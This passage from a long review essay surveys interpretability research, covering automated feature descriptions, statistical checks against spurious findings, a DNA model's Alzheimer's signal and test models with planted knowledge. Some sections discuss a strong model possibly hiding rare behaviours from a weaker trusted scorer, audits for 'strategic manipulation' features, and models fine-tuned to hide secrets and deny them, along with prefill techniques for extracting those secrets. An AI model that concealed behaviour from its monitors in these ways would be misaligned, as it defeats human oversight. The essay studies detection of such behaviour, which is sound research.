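5. A second model receives only the final description and predicts the unit's activity on new castings. The score is how well these predictions match the real activity.

Some systems divide this work among several agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to find features that distinguish a category of text and another to explain them. *NeuronScope* has agents separate a neuron's meanings, describe each one, and revise the descriptions based on how well they match the neuron's activity. Its descriptions matched the activity better than those from systems that make a single attempt.

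Agents can also group units before drawing conclusions. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested hypotheses about how agents' behaviour changed during training, such as whether they made more formal proposals of alliance. A hypothesis passed if it was understandable and helped with prediction. The pass rate was 21% for hypotheses from a language model that summarised the transcripts, 45% for those from single SAE features and 90% for those from groups of related features. The samples were small, with 20 hypotheses from single features, but the gap is large. Grouping would also reduce the number of descriptions that people have to read.

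#### Good scores and rare cases

The neuron descriptions from Tigges and colleagues scored well, at least for strong activations. But one neuron in their study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

Suppose one in 100 of that neuron's strong activations is about tornadoes. A random sample of 50 will contain no tornadoes about 60% of the time, so the agent will probably miss the second mode. Even if the sample contains one, a description that mentions only Colorado is still right about the other 49. A score averaged over typical text therefore gives the agent almost no reason to look for the exception, which may be the discovery that microscope AI is meant to provide. Agents can do better by first sorting a unit's activity into modes and then testing each mode separately, as Tigges and colleagues do, but this only works for modes that appear in the data.

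Many scores also test only half of what a description implies. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate whether a feature's concept was present when the feature fired, and for strong activations it nearly always was. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A feature labelled "sulphur" could pass their test even if it failed to fire on half of all sulphur-rich castings.

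### Who checks the describer

The judge that scores a description is usually a language model too, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. The safest score compares the description's predictions with the unit's recorded activity, which does not depend on a judge's opinion. Ratings of whether a description fits some examples are weaker evidence. Comparing an agent's explanation of a well-known circuit with the published one is weaker still, since the agent may have seen the published explanation in its training data.

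Repeated descriptions of the same feature can disagree. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives three automated explanations for one feature in Gemma 3 27B. In the first, the feature marks the assistant describing itself with the words "but" and "I". In the second, it marks passages where the assistant introduces its identity, training and capabilities, and in the third, the assistant's long, multi-paragraph answers. The words the feature promotes include "Developers", "Capabilities" and "OpenAI", which favours the second explanation. Someone who saw only the third would look for long answers instead of passages where the assistant introduces itself.

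Retraining an SAE can also change its units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". Before paying for millions of descriptions, the alloy laboratory could estimate the size of both problems by running the agent three times on each of a few hundred units, and again on a retrained SAE.

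#### Describing a stronger model

So far, researchers have often used a more capable model to describe a less capable one. Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026) that GPT-4 wrote the explanations of GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Claude 3 Opus, which rated the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, was the larger model. Microscope AI would be most valuable on the strongest model available, which by definition has no stronger model to describe it.

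A weaker model may fail to understand what a unit does. Barez cites work by Li and colleagues from 2025, in which models trained to explain their own computations did better than outside models. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may have a similar advantage, since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, but people who don't trust the model have little reason to trust its copy.

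One compromise is to let the strong model propose descriptions and a weaker, trusted model score them. Scoring catches descriptions that predict badly on ordinary cases. The weaker model must also be able to use the description, which makes it more likely that a person can too. But the strong model could, deliberately or by accident, describe the common cases accurately and leave out the rare mode, and the score would barely change. To catch this, the trusted model would have to choose its own test cases and include unusual ones.

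### Reading only what bears on a question

The alternative is to start with a question and examine only the units that help answer it. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved in this direction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into readable parts. That team now focuses on monitoring for misbehaviour that models do not mention in their written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

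The two teams changed direction for different reasons. Lindsey stresses urgency, since newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and real incidents need investigating. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is more critical of the earlier methods. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, and he doesn't think it learned much from this. In another project, the method that worked was subtracting the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts. Neither account shows that a full decomposition is impossible, and both teams chose their new direction for safety work, not for learning about the world.

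Selective reading is far cheaper. Suppose that 500 units account for most of the alloy network's advantage on castings that the theories get wrong. Even at 50 dollars per unit, investigating them thoroughly would cost 25,000 dollars, a fortieth of the price of brief descriptions for 10 million neurons. In a real example of narrowing the search, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find those behind a trained behaviour. Barez proposes a more general method in which a specialist asks a question in ordinary language and an agent turns it into hypotheses about the model's internals, then tests them. Locating the relevant parts first also avoids translating every layer into words.

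Selective reading gives up the chance to find things nobody thought to ask about. The laboratory can ask why the network predicts a crack in one casting and not in another, but it would never ask about a relation between cooling and grain shape that matters for a different kind of failure, even if the network had learned one. Failing to find something among 500 units is also weak evidence that it is absent from the millions left unread, and the method that picked the 500 may have skipped an important unit. This trade is reasonable for the modest version of microscope AI, where the network's successes show where to look, but the strong version has no such guide.

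### Closed frontier models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Cammarata says that neurons look similar in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but inneratom-ai points out that the sparsity measurements in Goodfire's follow-up paper all come from a single model with 35 billion parameters. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these techniques apply to models whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

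Companies use interpretability on their own closed models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company inspected Claude Mythos Preview with an SAE trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It then picked out the features that mattered, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. The audit covered only selected features from one layer, which is far from a full account of the model.

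Outsiders cannot repeat such work, and companies publish only part of it. Templeton and colleagues did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their graphs, partly for competitive reasons. Without the model's size, nobody outside Anthropic can use the 34 million features to estimate how large a dictionary a bigger model would need. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A deal could lead to the first test of Goodfire's methods on OpenAI's models, but the public would learn the result only if the companies published it.

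## Telling knowledge about the world from artefacts

Suppose that the alloy laboratory has extracted a rule from its network: traces of bismuth make fast-cooled castings crack. The rule could be wrong in four ways:

- The method invented it. The same tools would have produced an equally convincing rule from a network that had learned nothing.
- Chance produced it. The inspectors tested so many features that a few were bound to line up with cracking.
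- The training data contain the pattern, but metal does not follow it. Perhaps one foundry supplied nearly all the castings with bismuth, and its moulds were damp.
- The network holds the rule and is mistaken. It saw only a few castings with bismuth, all of them cooled slowly, and generalised wrongly to the rest.

Better interpretability can prevent only some of these errors. The inspectors have misread the network if the error comes from the method or from chance, but if it comes from the data or the network itself, they have read the network correctly and still learned something false about metal.

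### Chance and the dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for how many would match by chance.

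*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that analyses of neural networks can produce "dead salmons", which are explanations for systems known to contain no relevant mechanism. The simplest example uses BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights instead of trained ones. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). This means that a correlation at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

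The problem grows with the size of the dictionary. Suppose that an SAE for the alloy network has a million features and that none of them has anything to do with cracking. If the inspectors test each one and accept p below 0.001, they should expect

$$10^6 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

false positives. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, they need a much stricter threshold for each test:

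$$\frac{0.05}{10^6} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, makes weak effects hard to detect. With 2,000 test castings, a feature would need a correlation of about 0.12 with cracking to pass. With 80 castings it would need about 0.55, which few real effects reach.

Another method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. If the laboratory accepts one false finding in ten and 200 features pass, the threshold is (200/10⁶) × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 400 times less strict. That may suit a laboratory that plans to cast trial pieces anyway. The inspectors could also search freely in half of their records, pick the 50 most promising features and test only those on the other half. A threshold of 0.05/50 = 0.001 is then strict enough. With any of these methods, they must count every layer, dictionary and dataset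 they tried, including those they abandoned.

Picking the best of many features can mislead people about trained models too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the SAE features that best predicted the labels of various datasets. Some were unrelated to the dataset's subject, and others had incorrect automated descriptions.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations in the random BERT, but it cannot remove real effects that come from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

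Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated the feature. For the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred.

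The features from random networks, however, mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts should. Simon and Zou saw the same pattern in their shuffled protein model. One explanation that Heap and colleagues consider is that text already consists of many distinct elements that each occur rarely, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. If so, the structure that the SAEs found in random networks is a property of text. Similarly, an untrained copy of the alloy network would probably have a feature for boron because its inputs list the boron content.

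Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while fixing either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random values. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. These baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs on the usual tests:

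| Test | Random baselines | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from individual features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This means that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Ordinary SAEs may still learn something, because each direction in the looser version could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

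The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the whole analysis on many random copies of the network and count how often they do as well as the real one. With B copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that match or beat the real network}}{B+1}$$

If none of 100 copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

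Probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but this test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the token embeddings. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap was clear towards the last layer. The model had learned some geography, since training also produced the embeddings, but it would be mostly wrong to credit the whole result to the later layers.

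### One network, many explanations

A finding can pass all of these tests and still be only one of several that fit the evidence. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the evidence allows only one answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example that can be adapted to alloys. Suppose the network raises an alarm if either of two units, A and B, is active, and both copy the input "bismuth present". If an inspector deletes either unit alone, the alarm still works. A circuit through A, a circuit through B and a circuit through both all reproduce every output. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because the circuits through A and B are the same size. To tell these circuits apart, the inspector has to switch A on when there is no bismuth. The alarm then sounds, which a circuit through B alone would not predict. The same test on B rules out a circuit through A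 alone, leaving only the circuit with both units.

In that example the inspector knows which intervention to try. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied what happens without that knowledge. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

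They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying them out. They tested each match by copying the neurons' values from one input to another and checking whether the output changed as it should if those neurons were carrying out the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

These are toy networks, and many of the interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to a neuron. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer interpretations, so large models that do many things may also have fewer.

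Networks that behave alike can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found similar differences between language models that differed only in their random seed.

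He and colleagues also worked out when interventions can settle a claim about a mechanism. Let D be the information that an average intervention provides for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. To be sure of establishing a true claim, with at most a probability α of asserting a false one, an experimenter needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

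interventions. With α at 5% and D at 0.01, that is about 300. If the rival mechanism gives the same results in every experiment the inspectors can run, D is zero and no number of experiments is enough. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits and confirmed 220.

This result is compatible with the many explanations of XOR. A typical claim was that some set of, say, three or fewer attention heads is enough to carry the answer, which can be true even if another set is also enough.

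For microscope AI, it often does not matter which explanation is right. All 85 circuits compute XOR, so someone who only wanted to learn the function could use any of them. The choice matters when two explanations fit the existing records but lead to different predictions about new cases. Suppose one explanation of the alloy network is that bismuth weakens the boundaries between grains, and another is that it makes the grains larger. Both reproduce all of the network's predictions, but a foundry that believed the second would try to make the grains smaller, and its castings might crack anyway.

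### World models and shortcuts

A network can predict accurately by using shortcuts that work on its training data and fail elsewhere, so even a correct account of the network may not be a correct account of the world. Earlier tests for such shortcuts, including one by Vafa and others (2024), examined a trained model's outputs on a single task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examined how a model adapts to new tasks. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that depend on the planets' masses, velocities and positions.

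The experiment had four steps:

1. They simulated planets orbiting their suns in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, it explained more than 99.99% of the variation.
2. They fine-tuned it on 100 small artificial datasets, each a simple function of the masses, velocities and positions. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.
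3. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces. Its predictions for the rest were poor.
4. They fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Across five groups, it returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that directly received the masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

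Part of the failure may come from the task. Kepler predicted orbits almost perfectly from their geometry, without any concept of force, and a transformer can probably continue an ellipse similarly. A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the training data contained little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what networks can learn in general, but stronger evidence that they need not learn more than their training requires. According to Vafa and colleagues, a different kind of network did recover the law of gravitation in 2023, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

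In their experiments with the board game Othello, models instead seemed to learn just enough about the board to choose a legal move. They trained the models on lists of moves and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. An alloy network that has to predict only whether a casting cracks might likewise merge castings that have the same risk for different physical reasons. Inspectors would then find one concept, "high risk", where metallurgists would want two mechanisms.

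The laboratory could use the same idea to run a quick test before it spends months on inspection. It could fine-tune the network on a few measurements of a related quantity, such as the amount of liquid left late in freezing. If the network learns this no faster than an untrained copy, it probably contains little of the physics the laboratory hopes to extract. Othello models that did better on Vafa and colleagues' test also learned new facts about the board more accurately.

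### A ladder of checks

No single check covers all four kinds of error. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of how strongly each supports the claim that a finding is true of the world.

| Check | What the alloy laboratory would do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights | The trained network may contain the feature but not use it |
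| Intervention | Change the bismuth feature and see whether the predictions change | The network may be using a false rule |
| Independent models | Train other networks from different random starts and with different designs | All of them may have learned the same bias from the same records |
| Held-out data | Test the rule on castings from foundries that supplied no training data | The new foundries may have the same habits as the old ones |
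| Simple rule | Write the rule as a formula and compare its accuracy with the network's | The rule may track the cause of cracking without describing it |
| New experiment | Cast pairs of pieces that differ only in bismuth | The effect may be limited to the conditions tested |

The laboratory should compare independent models by the rules they imply, not by their circuits, because equally good networks can use different circuits. If five networks all predict that bismuth is harmful only in fast-cooled castings, it matters little whether they represent this the same way. A rule that only one of the five follows is more likely to be an accident of that network's training.

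Held-out data help expose artefacts only if they come from a different source than the training data. If the laboratory sets aside a random tenth of its records, that tenth will include castings from the foundry with damp moulds, and the false rule will pass the test.

If a simple rule taken from a network keeps the network's accuracy on outside data, that is stronger evidence of knowledge about the world than the network's own accuracy there, because it shows that the inspectors have found the part responsible for that accuracy. The evidence is stronger the more of the network's advantage over the best theory the rule keeps.

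A laboratory can sometimes skip checks. If 50 pairs of trial castings crack as the rule predicts, the laboratory doesn't need to know whether the circuit behind the rule was unique. The easier checks help decide which rules are worth testing by experiment, and they matter most when an experiment is slow, expensive or impossible.

### The Alzheimer's signal

Goodfire's work on Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood, is one of the few cases where researchers have tested a finding far enough to show how well supported it is. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the study, which Goodfire carried out with Prima Mente, the model's developer. The version of Pleiades in the study has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, including methylation (chemical marks on DNA) and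 the fragments of DNA that circulate in blood.

Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades with blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and the groups were well matched for age and sex. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment. Using an SAE and an estimate of each feature's effect on the classifier, the researchers found nine features that accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

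The model's representation of DNA fragment length formed a U-shaped curve that bent differently around 147 and 167 base pairs. These lengths make biological sense because DNA inside a cell winds around clusters of protein to form nucleosomes, and the two lengths correspond to one nucleosome without and with its connecting stretch of DNA.

Goodfire reports no comparison with an untrained copy of Pleiades. The comparison would matter because length is a basic property of the input, and a random network might represent it well. However, it could not show that the disease classifier relies on length, which was the more important claim. The evidence for that claim is an indirect form of intervention, because the researchers estimated each feature's effect from gradients and do not describe deleting the nine features to check.

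The researchers also did not look for the signal in an independently trained model. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes two smaller versions of Pleiades, with 90 million and 600 million parameters, so a partial comparison should be possible. However, versions trained on the same DNA and tested on the same 81 people would share any bias in those samples.

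The researchers built a simple rule. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. To narrow these down, they ran a selection procedure on 100 resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates it picked at least 90 times. They then combined these 11 in a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

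Selecting from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people risks chance findings. If none of the candidates were related to the disease, about 124 would still pass a test at p below 0.05. Resampling gives limited protection, because a strong coincidence among these 81 people will reappear in most resamples. Testing the finished rule on other people gives much better protection.

For that test Goodfire used 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, whose participants differed in age and method of diagnosis. OPTIMA's staff may also have collected and sequenced the samples differently. Goodfire measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the rule gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect rule gives 1.

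| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Mix of cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but its interval starts just above 0.5. It also overlaps widely with the intervals for the other two kinds of measurement, so 25 people are too few to show that length is a better signal than the others. The combined score of 0.84 comes from the best of several combinations that the researchers tried on the same 25 people, so it will probably be somewhat lower in a new group.

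It is also unclear how much of Pleiades' performance the simple rule keeps. Goodfire describes the full model as comparable to leading tests based on proteins in blood, but does not compare its score with that of the 11 measurements.

The researchers also applied the rule to a dataset on Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, and suggest that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. The rule may instead not carry over to this dataset at all. Only a test on Alzheimer's patients measured in the same way as the Parkinson's patients could distinguish the two explanations.

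Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length has not yet been proven to reflect the disease. The length of DNA fragments in a blood sample can depend on how staff handled the sample. If the clinic processed patients' samples later than those of healthy volunteers, for example, the model could have learned to detect the delay. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw values. This cancels anything that shifts all regions equally, but not handling differences that affect some regions more than others.

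Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way. These could show whether the rule predicts the disease, and would narrow the intervals considerably. To learn whether the disease itself changes the fragments, researchers would need samples collected and processed in the same way by staff who didn't know who was ill. They would also need laboratory work on how dying brain and immune cells cut up their DNA.

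## Test models with planted knowledge

Goodfire can test its Alzheimer's rule on more patients, but those tests won't show what else Pleiades learned that the researchers missed. Measuring that requires a model whose contents someone already knows. Researchers therefore build test models with planted ground truth, which is knowledge they deliberately put into a model so that they can mark an extraction right or wrong.

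Suppose the alloy laboratory hides 20 rules about cracking in a test network and asks inspectors to find them. The inspectors make 30 claims, and 12 are correct, each matching a different rule. Precision (the share of claims that are correct) and recall (the share of rules found) are then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{12}{20} = 60\%$$

For a network trained on real castings, the laboratory could still estimate precision by casting trial pieces to check each claim. It could not calculate recall, because nobody would know how many rules there were to find. A method that found only one rule in twenty would look excellent if that rule was correct.

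The planted knowledge can be a program compiled into the network, the state of a board game, a fact or secret added through extra training, or a rule that determines the answers in the training data.

### Programs compiled into transformers

The surest way to know what a network does is to write its program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool for this, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the text "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP writes 1 at every x and 0 everywhere else, and an attention head averages those numbers over the positions so far. Because we know the program, we can reject an inspector's report that the head searches for the most recent x with more confidence than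 we could for an ordinary network.

Compiled networks are unnaturally clean, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every quantity has its own place in the residual stream, so a method can do well on them without ever separating overlapping concepts. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to follow the compiled programs:

1. They ran the compiled network and the new one on the same input, but replaced the activations of one part with those from a different input.
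2. They rewarded the new network when its output changed in the same way as the compiled network's.
3. They also replaced activations in parts that should play no role, and penalised any change in the output.

An earlier version of this training lacked step 3, and parts of the network that should have been idle affected its output. The collection has 86 networks, and the weights of the trained versions look much more like those of ordinary transformers. Because Gupta and colleagues knew the correct circuits, they could compare methods for finding them. On a set of 16 networks, a method that deletes connections and checks the effect clearly beat a rival, although the difference between the two had been hard to see in an earlier comparison.

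Each of these networks performs only one task, so it has too few concepts for superposition to appear. Adding more programs is also difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce its program on new inputs, and another program took too long to compile, which left 8. Those 8 may be the programs that networks learn most easily.

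*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest test of this kind, in which AI agents explain circuits. The agents received the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks. For each of the 163 parts in those circuits, they chose one of five labels and described in words what the part does. In the program that counts x's, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

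The best agent chose the right label 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The best written descriptions scored 0.59 out of 1, and the best agent worked out what the whole network does in 83% of cases. The weakest agent got 67% of the labels right but identified the network's task only 25% of the time. These circuits have about two parts on average, and their programs count, sort or match things, so the agents only had to recognise familiar operations.

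MIB, a benchmark from 2025, instead scores a circuit by how faithfully it reproduces the full model's behaviour, according to Khan and colleagues. This works on ordinary models, but a high score does not show that the model uses that circuit, since several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, as in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

### Answer keys for dictionaries

Board games let researchers test interpretability methods without planting knowledge in a model. The moves so far determine where every piece stands, so researchers can check whether a feature tracks a particular square. Karvonen and others used Othello and chess this way in 2024 to evaluate sparse autoencoders. A model trained on lists of moves also learns to infer the board from them, which is closer than planted knowledge to how a model would learn about alloys.

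But the answer key describes the board, and the model may represent something else, as Vafa and colleagues' Othello models seemed to. If an SAE has no feature for a square, either the SAE missed it or the model never represented it, and researchers cannot tell which by checking the board.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this uncertainty by leaving out the model. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some directions can be active only when another one is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some tend to occur together. The researchers then trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of directions, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

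The best SAE detected the features with an average $F_1$ of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974. The type of SAE that reconstructed the activations most accurately was poor at finding the features, so reconstruction accuracy was a poor indicator of how well an SAE found them. Every concept in this test is a direction, so the SAEs' mistakes cannot come from concepts that are curved or otherwise hard to represent as directions. The classifiers' higher score is little help to someone looking for a new concept, who has no labels to train one with.

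The test also does not measure how well SAEs find very rare concepts. Even the rarest feature is active about once in 2,000 activations, so it appears roughly 100,000 times in the 200 million samples used to train each SAE. The rare concepts that SAEs for real models tend to miss appear far less often. Because the artificial features have no meaning, the test cannot show whether anyone could name them or work out how they interact.

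Researchers can also use synthetic data to check the benchmarks. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on real language models, measures SAE quality only indirectly because nobody knows those models' true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data, added a perfect SAE built from the true directions, and checked whether better SAEs scored higher.

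One of the tests takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the SAE entries most closely linked to gender. The synthetic version of this test ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another test's usual score had almost no correlation with true quality. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

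A third test, which uses a few SAE entries to detect a known concept, tracked true quality reasonably well. But almost every SAE scored above 99% on its easiest version, even though the similarity between their entries and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the scores for automated descriptions this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

### Secrets, false facts and odd habits

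Fine-tuning can implant knowledge in a real language model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced secret-word models of the kind that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test activation oracles. While one model gave hints about "smile", the logit lens showed the word clearly between layers 30 and 37.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) extended this to three kinds of secret. One model hides a word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that makes text look like random characters, and refuses to reveal what the instruction says. The third answers questions as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, tries to guess the secret. It receives the output of one technique at a time,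 so the researchers can compare its success rate with and without that technique.

When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, the best techniques did not look inside the model. For example, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish. Techniques of this type succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse on the secret word. The logit lens and SAEs generally helped the auditor too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest they helped less because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret. An inspector of the alloy network would likewise have to find castings for which the network uses a rule before reading the rule from its activations.

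These models have been useful for comparing later methods, including activation oracles and HARP, but the way researchers implant a secret can make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without any unrelated conversation. The secret word then affected the models' activations so strongly that internal methods looked much better than they should have. The final versions were trained on at least ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data.

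Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the same problem in 33 test models. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random web pages, then added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded with something like a manual for baking cakes. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than 30 times as successful at identifying specific details of the training as agents that could only talk to the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

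That remedy is unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models: false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for an activation oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

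The oracles' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the quirk. On average, oracles identified it 41% of the time in the trained models, but only 11% of the time when the researchers had included it in the data for the model's original post-training. The researchers also trained 96 new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, and oracles identified the quirk only 16% of the time in these. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk. The alloy laboratory would have no such copy, because its network learned everything together.

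Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier training to be even harder to detect, but they did not plant any during pretraining, and their models had only about a billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that scores on fine-tuned secrets overstate how well the same methods would find what a model learned in pretraining. The secret-keeping models pose a harder problem than microscope AI in one respect, because they were trained to deny having their secrets.

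### Inspection compared with plain questions

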